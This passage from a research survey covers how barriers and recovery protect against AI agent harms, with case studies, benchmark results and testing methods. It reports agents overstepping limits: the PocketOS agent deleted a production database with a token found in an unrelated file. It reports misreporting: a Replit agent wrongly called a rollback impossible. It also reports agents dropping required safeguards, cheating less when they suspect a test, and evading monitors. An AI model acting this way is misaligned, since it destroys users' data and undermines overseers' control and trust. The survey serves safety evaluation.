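|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Task requirements and scope fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
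| Policy on actions during the run | 32% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

The figure for checkpoints understates how useful they are, probably because a checkpoint can't detect an error by itself. Wang and colleagues also found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, assuming something triggered the rollback. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. A rollback that adds a note about the failure, as AgentRewind's does, might have rescued some of those runs.

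The results are a rough guide. People hadn't checked the language model's judgements, although in the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the error within one step of the human choice 59% of the time. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the agents' own workspace, so the study provides little evidence about payments or deleted databases.

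Wang and colleagues also found failures that a confining mechanism caused. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the agent in charge, which ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The filter worked as intended, but the harness had no sensible way to continue or stop after a block.

### The PocketOS deletion

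On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the damage in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't work. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete production data. A single request deleted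 the live database in nine seconds.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but the token did not enforce them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may be right, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

Crane wrote that the deletion had also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and began rebuilding recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had signed up in the missing months were not in the restored database, but the payment system kept charging them. Any rollback can leave this kind of mismatch between a company's records and the outside world.

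In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable, that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and that it recovered all the data. Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery, which helps explain why his account differs. Crane also says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both agree that this token had far more access than its job required.

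Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copies Railway used, but the agent's request hadn't erased them. An operator should therefore keep at least one backup that the agent can't delete with any credential it can reach. This requires a permission limit, so the restorative mechanism depends on a confining one.

PocketOS couldn't have counted on being rescued. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same type of request, and a Railway employee replied in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which agents tend to use, did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for both. The delay makes a deletion reversible if somebody notices in time, and Crane had contacted Railway within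 ten minutes.

Landes's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* compares the case with an earlier one involving Replit, a company that offers a coding agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Lemkin could restore the data himself, whereas Crane had to wait for his host. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there, so the agent that caused the damage shouldn't also judge whether it is repairable.

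Some companies may have no copy to restore from. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, which then couldn't air.

### A thousand harmful attempts

A calculation shows how much the two kinds can add to each other. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmful attempts and a barrier stops 95% of them. Of the harms that still occur, 20% are irreversible. A detector flags 90% of the reversible harms, and the operator undoes 80% of those.

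| Protection | Harms that occur | Irreversible | Reversible and detected | Restored | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier alone | 50 | 10 | – | – | 50 |
| Recovery alone | 1,000 | 200 | 720 | 576 | 424 |
| Both | 50 | 10 | 36 | about 29 | about 21 |

Recovery removes more than half of the harms that get past the barrier, although it looks poor by itself. Even perfect detection and repair would leave the 10 irreversible harms, so only a better barrier could bring the total below 10. The count also overstates the benefit of recovery, because it counts a repaired harm as no harm.

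The figure of 21 depends on the errors being independent, meaning that the detector is as likely to notice each of the 50 attempts that pass the barrier as any other attempt. The errors are often not independent, because a barrier tends to stop the obvious attempts, and the ones that remain are harder for any detector to recognise.

The problem is worse if the barrier and the detector use the same language model. Suppose the barrier is a filter that uses a model to classify refund requests as legitimate or not, and the wording of a customer's complaint leads the model to accept a false claim. If the detector later gives the same model the same complaint, the model will probably make the same mistake. If the detector catches only 30% of the harms that pass the filter, about 40 harms remain instead of 21. If it catches none, the recovery system adds nothing and all 50 remain. Two different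 models may also make the same mistake, since developers train them on similar text and both would receive the same misleading complaint.

The two checks therefore work better when they rely on different evidence. The billing company could use a model to screen refunds beforehand and an ordinary program to compare the payment provider's transactions with the ledger every night. A persuasive complaint can fool the model without changing the totals that the program compares. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view from their failed runs. They cite earlier findings that a checker with the same information as the agent adds little, and they recommend checkers that read what the agent overlooked.

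The remaining harm also depends on which attempts the barrier stops. Suppose it stops 99% of the irreversible attempts and 94% of the reversible ones. It still stops 950 of the 1,000, but only 2 of the remaining 50 are irreversible, and about 15 harms are left after recovery. If all 50 were irreversible, recovery couldn't undo any of them. An operator with limited time should therefore put the strictest limits on payments, messages and permanent deletions, and rely more on recovery for file edits.

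### SafeHarness: detect, roll back, restrict, return

SafeHarness, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, links the two kinds of mechanism so that an alarm leads to tighter limits. It sorts the agent's tools into five risk levels: reading only, writing, running programs, using the network, and destroying things.

A separate model evaluates the tool calls that fixed rules can't classify. If the result is still uncertain, the model checks the agent's earlier steps and decides whether the call came from the user's request or from planted instructions.

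If planted instructions caused the alarm, the harness restores the latest checkpoint, which includes the agent's memory, and removes the riskiest level of tools. Another alarm removes the next level, and after four alarms the agent can only read. If a call merely looks unsafe, the harness removes one level of tools without a rollback. The agent gets one level back after each run of safe actions, for example five.

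The harness also tracks the last 20 actions. If more than 30% of them broke a rule or raised an alarm, the model judges every call, including those the fixed rules would have approved. This makes it harder for an attacker to succeed with a series of slightly suspicious steps.

Returning permissions gradually prevents one alarm from restricting the agent for the rest of its job, but the permissions can return before anyone has removed the cause. Suppose a complaint with hidden instructions triggers a rollback, and the billing agent loses permission to issue refunds. After five harmless steps it can issue them again, even though the complaint is still in the queue. For a serious attack, it would be safer to return the permission only after someone has dealt with the source.

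Lin and colleagues tested three agent designs on 200 tasks, both without an attack and under five types of attack. These are the averages with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode:

| Agent design | Unsafe runs, no defence | Unsafe runs, safety instructions only | Unsafe runs, SafeHarness | Meaningful responses, no defence | Meaningful responses, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51% | 41% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
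| Agent with a critic | 45% | 32% | 26% | 87% | 78% |
| Agent that learns skills | 62% | 54% | 39% | 95% | 95% |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe runs in every case, but more than a quarter of runs were still unsafe. For the agent with a critic, a paragraph of safety instructions achieved about 70% of SafeHarness's reduction in unsafe runs without lowering the response rate. False entries in the conversation history remained difficult to handle, and 56% of the skill-learning agent's runs under that attack were unsafe even with SafeHarness.

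Because the comparison is between whole systems, it doesn't separate the effect of rollback from that of the filters and permission limits. The tools were also simulated, so no rollback involved a real payment or customer.

The evaluation also isn't fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini both acted as the judge inside SafeHarness and scored the results. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harm, SafeHarness lets the action through and the evaluation counts it as safe. Lin and colleagues used fixed rules as a cross-check, but they acknowledge that language-model judges may share blind spots. They also didn't test SafeHarness against attackers who know how it works.

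Fokou more severely tests a similar combination, Parallax, which pairs a validator with saved state. Fokou assumes that an attacker already controls the model, and sends harmful tool calls straight to the validator. In its default setting, the validator blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, or all but three. This is a better test for deliberate evasion because the result doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. But it tests only the validator, and doesn't measure how well the saved state would have repaired the damage from the other three attacks.

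### When recovery drops a protection

Agents also recover from ordinary faults by themselves. If a tool fails, the agent may retry it, use another tool or change its plan. These responses restore progress on the task but not necessarily a safe state. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether agents keep the original safeguards when they change course.

Suppose an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading the report to an outside service. The scanner is unavailable, so the agent uploads the report unscanned. The user sees a completed task. Nobody has planted an instruction or broken into anything.

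Ma and colleagues gave seven models 12 kinds of task. Each task required a protection: a backup before changing a file, a scan before an upload, or an access check before a database query. In some runs nothing failed, in some a random fault occurred, and in others the researchers made the protective service fail.

| Condition | Completed runs | Protection dropped after a fault | Sensitive action without protection, for any reason |
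|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | – | 33.5% |
| Random fault | 247 | 9 (3.6%) | 37.2% |
| Fault in the protective service | 249 | 41 (16.5%) | 49.4% |

The random faults are the most like everyday problems. Their rate is lower partly because they affected the agents less often. In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped a protection after a fault, the agent still finished the task, so a test based only on the result would count those runs as successes.

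The bigger problem is in the first row, where a third of runs lacked the required protection even without a fault. In runs with targeted faults, GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. An operator can't assume that an agent will carry out a safeguard written into its procedure, whether or not a fault occurs.

Better information didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with four models, the agents could check a signed record showing whether the protection had succeeded. In 68 runs, an agent learned from a valid record that the protection had not succeeded and went ahead anyway.

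For the billing agent, the most worrying example is a backup failure, because it disables the restorative mechanism just before an edit that may need it. If the agent edits the customer table anyway and the edit is wrong, the engineer has no checkpoint to restore.

Ma and colleagues propose ARGUS, a system that keeps the required protections separate from the agent's plan. For example, the operator might require an exact copy of a file to exist before anyone changes it. The agent can make the copy with any tool, but ARGUS checks that it matches the original before allowing the change. If the agent edits first and copies afterwards, the copy is useless as a backup, and ARGUS rejects the plan. Likewise, a scan counts only for the exact version of the file the agent scanned.

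ARGUS can try out a new plan on copies of the files before the plan runs, and it checks the requirements again just before each sensitive action. The second check is necessary because someone may have changed a file or withdrawn the agent's authorisation since the first.

In a separate experiment with 864 runs, agents without ARGUS lost a protection 97 times, while agents with it lost none in 576 runs. We should expect this result because ARGUS forbids exactly what the experiment counts as a loss. The number of tasks the agents could still finish is more informative. When the protective service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained what was missing and suggested a safe alternative, it completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to all 35. The agents had the same tools in both versions, so the gain came from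 guidance on how to use them.

ARGUS protects only the operations an operator has registered with it. If the billing agent finds another way to reach the customer table, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file, ARGUS cannot check for a backup.

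## How should each kind be evaluated, and how well does recovery work in use?

If 5% of the billing company's test runs end in harm, the company can't tell from that figure alone whether its filter is missing attacks, the agent has a route around the filter, or the rollback is failing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows a practice from safety-critical industries, which assess how often a component fails separately from how bad its failures are. A component that rarely fails may still be unacceptable if each failure is catastrophic. Tests of confinement mostly measure how often harm gets through, while tests of recovery measure how much of it remains.

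### Testing a barrier

An operator needs at least four measures to evaluate a barrier. The bypass rate is the share of harmful attempts that get past it. Coverage is the share of possible routes to a harm that the barrier controls. The false block rate is the share of legitimate actions it stops. Lost work is the work that fails or takes longer because of the barrier.

A low bypass rate means little without good coverage. In a test, a filter on the billing agent's refund tool may stop every harmful refund. But if the agent can also reach the payment provider from its shell, the filter and its test cover only one of two routes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token from an unrelated file, a route that few testers would have listed. To measure coverage, a tester can search the agent's environment for every credential, tool and network destination, then try the forbidden action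 through each one.

A few false blocks can prevent a lot of useful work. Suppose the agent completes 180 of 200 harmless repairs without the filter and 162 with it. The filter has prevented 10% of the repairs the agent would otherwise have completed, even if it wrongly blocked only one action in 500. A block in the middle of a job may end the job, whereas a block with a clear explanation may delay it by a minute. The tester can measure the lost work only by running the same harmless jobs with and without the filter, and should also count the time people spend on approvals.

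Tests of a fixed limit should mainly cover different kinds of action. A read-only account rejects every deletion for the same reason, so a tester learns little more from 300 attempts to delete a record than from one. Trying each kind of write command once, through each account the agent can use, is more useful. A filter that relies on a model needs more than one attempt of each kind, because it may pass one wording of a request and block another.

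### No bypasses in 300 attempts

Suppose a tester sends a filter 300 harmful requests and it blocks them all. The true bypass rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance that a filter with this rate blocks all of n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts.

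A bound of 1% may not be very reassuring, because a filter that later faces 10,000 harmful requests could let through 100 of them and still be consistent with the test. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 attempts without a bypass.

The attempts must also be independent. If the tester wrote 300 requests by rewording 20 basic tricks, the evidence is closer to 20 trials than to 300, so the relevant figure is closer to 3/20, or 15%, than to 3/300, or 1%.

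A bound on the bypass rate applies only to the tester's mixture of requests, so it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Suppose one in 10,000 of the wordings a tester might try gets past the filter. A test of 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of finding none that do, and the tester would then correctly conclude that the bypass rate is below 1%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and succeed every time.

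Measured miss rates vary greatly with the effort that testers put into their attacks. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), Griffin, Makins and colleagues tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production, keeping the tasks the same and changing only the method of producing harmful attempts. The monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of the attempts produced by reinforcement learning, depending on how far the researchers had optimised them. The researchers had developed every attack against other monitors, so an attacker may not need access to the target monitor.

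Even the higher figures don't give a miss rate for real use. Some test transcripts contained clues that real misbehaviour might lack, such as reasoning about a "side task" that didn't appear in the instructions the monitor saw. Griffin and colleagues regard estimating the rate in deployment from a measured rate as an open problem.

Testers can imitate a determined attacker more closely if they know the filter's rules, see which attempts fail and adapt. They should report how hard they tried along with the result. "Three people with the filter's source code found no bypass in two weeks" is more informative than "no bypass in 300 attempts", although it doesn't give a rate either.

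### Testing a recovery

Suppose the billing agent deletes 3,000 customer records at 10:00. An automatic check raises an alarm at 10:40, and by 10:46 an engineer has restored 2,940 of the records and restarted the service. The other 60 records were not in the checkpoint because those customers signed up after it was made. Meanwhile, the billing service has skipped 120 invoices. The company has 20 such incidents over a year.

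| Measure | Definition | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from leaving the safe state to the alarm | 40 minutes |
| Time to recover | Time from the alarm until the service works safely again | 6 minutes |
| Completeness | Share of the damage that the recovery repaired | 98% of the records and none of the invoices |
| Harm done meanwhile | Harm that occurred before the recovery finished | 120 skipped invoices |
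| Recovery rate | Share of all incidents that ended in a safe state | 16 of 20 |
| Recurrence | Share of recoveries after which the same fault returned | 4 of 16 |

Detection delay has to be measured from when the error enters, which may be long before anyone can see a problem. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the first error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a three-hour job, that would be about two hours. A company that measures from the first complaint would miss nearly all of this delay.

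The recovery rate has to include incidents that the detector missed. If a detector catches half of all incidents and the rollback repairs 90% of those, the recovery rate is 45%. A rate calculated from the company's incident log would be 90%, because the log omits undetected incidents. The company can estimate how many incidents the detector misses only by causing faults itself, so that it knows the total.

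MettleBench tells the agent when its work has failed a check, and BackBench starts each task after the harm has happened, so neither measures how long an agent or operator would take to notice the problem.

Operators of ordinary computer services often combine failures and repairs into one figure, called availability:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

If a service fails after every 100 hours of normal work and takes an hour to repair, its availability is 100/101, or 99.0%. Cutting the repair time to 6 minutes raises availability to 100/100.1, or 99.9%. For a web page that is either up or down, this is a real improvement.

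An agent's availability does not measure the harm it has already done. Suppose an agent sends 20 wrong refunds in the first minute of each failure. With either repair time, it would fail about ten times in 1,000 hours and send about 200 wrong refunds.

Availability can also look much too high if repair time is counted from the alarm rather than from the failure. If the agent works from damaged records for 10 hours before anyone notices, and the repair then takes 6 minutes, the true availability is 100/110.1, or 90.8%, but the company's dashboard would still show 99.9%.

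### Causing faults on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers therefore use fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault and observe what happens. They can repeat the same fault as often as they like and compare the results with a normal run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults into messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to tools. The tool saves matching records of the normal and faulty runs, but users have to compare them by hand.

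In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) used three methods to inject 15 types of fault into systems in which several agents work together. They changed agents' instructions, for example by telling one agent to accept everything another wrote. They intercepted and rewrote agents' outputs, for example by removing a requirement from a plan. They also redirected or duplicated messages without changing their content.

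Most agent benchmarks measure only whether the task succeeds, so a lucky retry looks the same as a good recovery. Jia and colleagues also measured three stages in between. Suppose they inject 100 faults, and the agents respond to 80, correct 60 and complete the task in 40 of those 80 runs. The response rate is 80%, the local repair rate is 75% (60/80), and the final success rate is 50% (40/80). A large gap between the repair and success rates means that agents often correct the immediate fault but fail because of its after-effects.

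In one study, agents responded to at least 85% of faulty tool calls and corrected every one they responded to. However, the lowest final success rate after these corrections was just over 61%.

The design of the system often mattered more than the model. MetaGPT writes software by passing work along a fixed sequence of agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and sends bad ones back. The table shows the share of tasks each system still completed after a fault, counting only tasks it could complete without one. The ranges cover the two models tested, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

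| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't work | 44% to 56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | at most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Order to trust another agent's work | 0% | 6% to 71% |
| Duplicated or misdirected messages | over 93% | not applicable |

Table-Critic did better because its judge rechecks each answer, while an error in MetaGPT's sequence passes to every later agent. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also found that structure affects resilience, with faulty agents lowering performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. MetaGPT handled duplicated messages well because its software filters them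 by fixed rules before any agent reads them.

The order to trust another agent produced the widest range of results across models. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, then put errors into the answers. The system completed 6% of its usual tasks with GPT-5, because the judge obeyed, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because the judge often checked the answers anyway. A model that follows instructions better is therefore a worse detector once somebody has corrupted its instructions. An operator can avoid relying on the detector to disobey by keeping its instructions where the agent and its data can't change them.

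A low score in these tests doesn't always mean poor recovery. Some of the contradictory instructions made the task impossible. When the researchers replaced "sort by revenue" with a request to organise the data appropriately, an agent could recover the original meaning only by asking, and some of the systems didn't let it ask. In a safety test, stopping to ask would be a good result.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults of a more ordinary kind into simulated tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Some calls timed out, some hit a limit on how often the agent could use a service, and others returned incomplete data or data in an unexpected format. A program then compared the final state with the goal, so no language model had to judge the result.

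When roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls had faults, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults. An agent that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. This difference could easily be due to chance. Usage limits caused the most trouble, because agents tended to abandon the task instead of waiting and retrying.

These results come from 20 tasks and two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. The fault count also seems to include only faults that returned an explicit error. Incomplete data could ruin a task without being counted, and an agent will usually recover much more easily from an error message than from a plausible wrong answer.

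### A recovery drill for the billing agent

The billing company could use fault injection to practise a full recovery. The drill below assumes that someone has given the agent write access to the customer table, which is when the company most needs its rollback to work.

| Stage | What happens | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The tester builds a copy of the billing system with invented customers and simulated payment and email services | The database, ledger, permissions and agent's notes at the start |
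| Plant the error | At step 12, test software alters a query result so that different customers look like duplicates | When the error entered |
| Cause the damage | If the agent hasn't deleted any records by step 40, a script deletes some through the agent's account | When the damage began |
| Lose a record | The test software crashes the harness just after it sends a $40 refund, before it saves a record of the payment | The provider's own list of payments |
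| Continue business | Five new customers sign up and the monthly billing run starts | Invoices that the service skips |
| Wait | Nobody warns the engineer on duty | Detection delay |
| Recover | The engineer follows the company's normal procedure with their normal access | Time to recover |
| Compare | A program checks the result against the starting state plus the five legitimate sign-ups | Completeness |
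| Resume | The agent starts the job again with the misleading query result still in place | Recurrence |

The company should write down what counts as a pass before the test. For example, it might require an alarm within 10 minutes, a working service 15 minutes later, all the deleted records restored, all five new customers kept, exactly one $40 refund, and a list of the skipped invoices. A restore that brings back the old records but erases the new customers would fail, even though the database would match the checkpoint.

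If no alarm sounds within two hours, the tester records a missed detection and tells the engineer to start the recovery anyway, so that the company still learns whether its rollback works. The company also needs some drills with no fault, to see how often the detector raises a false alarm and what work the engineer then throws away.

One successful drill isn't enough to show that recovery is reliable. In Gupta's travel tasks, with no injected faults, the simple agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but succeeded in both of two attempts at the same task only 75% of the time. If the agent resumes its job 30 times without repeating the deletion, the recurrence rate for that fault is below about 10% by the 3/n rule. Further drills could remove the newest checkpoint, disconnect the alarm or corrupt the agent's stored notes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and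 Control* (2026) suggests choosing faults by working through a published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail, and by replaying failures from earlier trials.

The drill itself must also be confined. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most testing only after it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. In the billing drill, the test system must have no working credentials for the real payment provider and no connection to it.

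### Models that suspect a test

A test result is less useful if the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36% for Opus 5.5 and objects that Anthropic's report barely estimates how much or in which direction the behaviour changed.

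In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

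Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail partly because it has misjudged what the test measures.

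A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation isn't a good reason to dismiss what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

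Monitoring in real use could help check test results, but it is also getting harder. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some measurements much more than others. If a script sends the forbidden command, a read-only account rejects it whatever the model believes, and the speed of a database restore doesn't depend on the model either. Test awareness can distort the bypass rate if the harmful attempts come from the model itself, because a suspicious model may not try. It can also distort measurements of any recovery that relies on the agent to notice its own mistake and request a rollback. In the billing drill, the script at step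 40 ensures that damage occurs even if the agent becomes unusually careful. To assess the agent's own behaviour, the company would do better to compare the drills with records of ordinary jobs.

### Public reports of recovery in real use

Drills and benchmarks test recovery under conditions that someone chose. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) instead looked for public evidence, up to 9 November 2026, of what happens when people use recovery mechanisms in their own work.

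The study covers 50 systems: 26 harnesses for coding agents, 12 runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research systems that propose a recovery method. For each system, Hapuarachchi searched for evidence on eight mechanisms, such as rollback, human approval and sandboxing. The grades ran from no evidence, through documentation, demonstrations and measured tests, to an identifiable user's report of using the mechanism in a real run. Feature requests and general statements about how somebody likes to work didn't count.

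This produced 128 reports of real use, one for each mechanism in each system where Hapuarachchi found any. The run recovered fully in 19, recovered partly in 54, and failed to recover in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
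| Logs used for recovery | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes combined | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for external effects | 0 | 0 |
| All | 128 | 19 |

Resuming from a checkpoint failed in 13 of the 27 reports about it and partly worked in another 13. Some users could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand. Others got their session back without its settings.

Rollbacks sometimes destroyed work that the user wanted to keep, or left edits that the user wanted to undo. A user of Aider, a coding agent, undid a bad edit and also lost their own changes that they hadn't committed to version control. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subordinate agents. In both cases the command worked as its developers had built it, but its recovery boundary wasn't the one the user expected.

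Human approval resulted in 7 full recoveries and 9 failures. Some users stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop. But a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stalled installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files from the user's home folders.

Logs had no outright failures, partly because they are meant to do less than rollbacks. A log doesn't restore anything, but an engineer can use it to see what happened and repair the damage.

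No harness offered compensation for an agent's external effects. Two of the long-running systems, Langflow and Letta, had something similar, but it only cleaned up the framework's own data when a later step failed. Compensation was described for six of the 12 research systems and had been tested for three. For 11 of the 12, Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone operating the system, and the evidence for the twelfth came from its vendor. A company that wants its agent to reverse a mistaken refund will therefore probably have to build that step itself.

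### Why these counts aren't failure rates

For 98 of the 128 reports, the user evidence came only from GitHub issues, which are public posts that people mostly file when something breaks. Someone whose rollback worked has little reason to file one, so the 15% figure doesn't establish how often recovery fully works.

Suppose people use a rollback feature 100,000 times and it works in 95% of cases. If one failure in 20 and one success in 1,000 lead to a public report, there will be 250 reports of failure and 95 of success. Failures would then make up 72% of the reports, although only 5% of uses failed.

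Comparisons between mechanisms are somewhat more reliable because this bias affects all of them, though perhaps not equally. People are probably more likely to report a lost file than an unhelpful log. The reports are most useful as a list of things that can go wrong, and several would make good drills. For example, the billing company could test whether a restored session keeps its permission settings, or whether a rollback also undoes the work of subordinate agents.

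Language models did much of the classification, which adds another source of error. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded all 50 systems without seeing the other's answers, and they gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. In 35 of those 298, they agreed that someone had used a mechanism in real work but disagreed about whether the run had recovered, so the split between full, partial and failed recovery is less certain than the total of 128.

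Other language-model agents settled the disagreements by rechecking the written rules and the saved sources. Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade and outcome against the evidence. This makes obvious errors less likely, but no second person graded the reports independently, and agreement was measured only between two models. Hapuarachchi also helped develop RAC, one of the research systems that had tested compensation, and the study discloses this.

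A harness could provide much better evidence by counting every rollback, including successful ones, and recording whether the user had to repair anything afterwards. Hapuarachchi found that harness projects seldom publish measurements of their recovery features.
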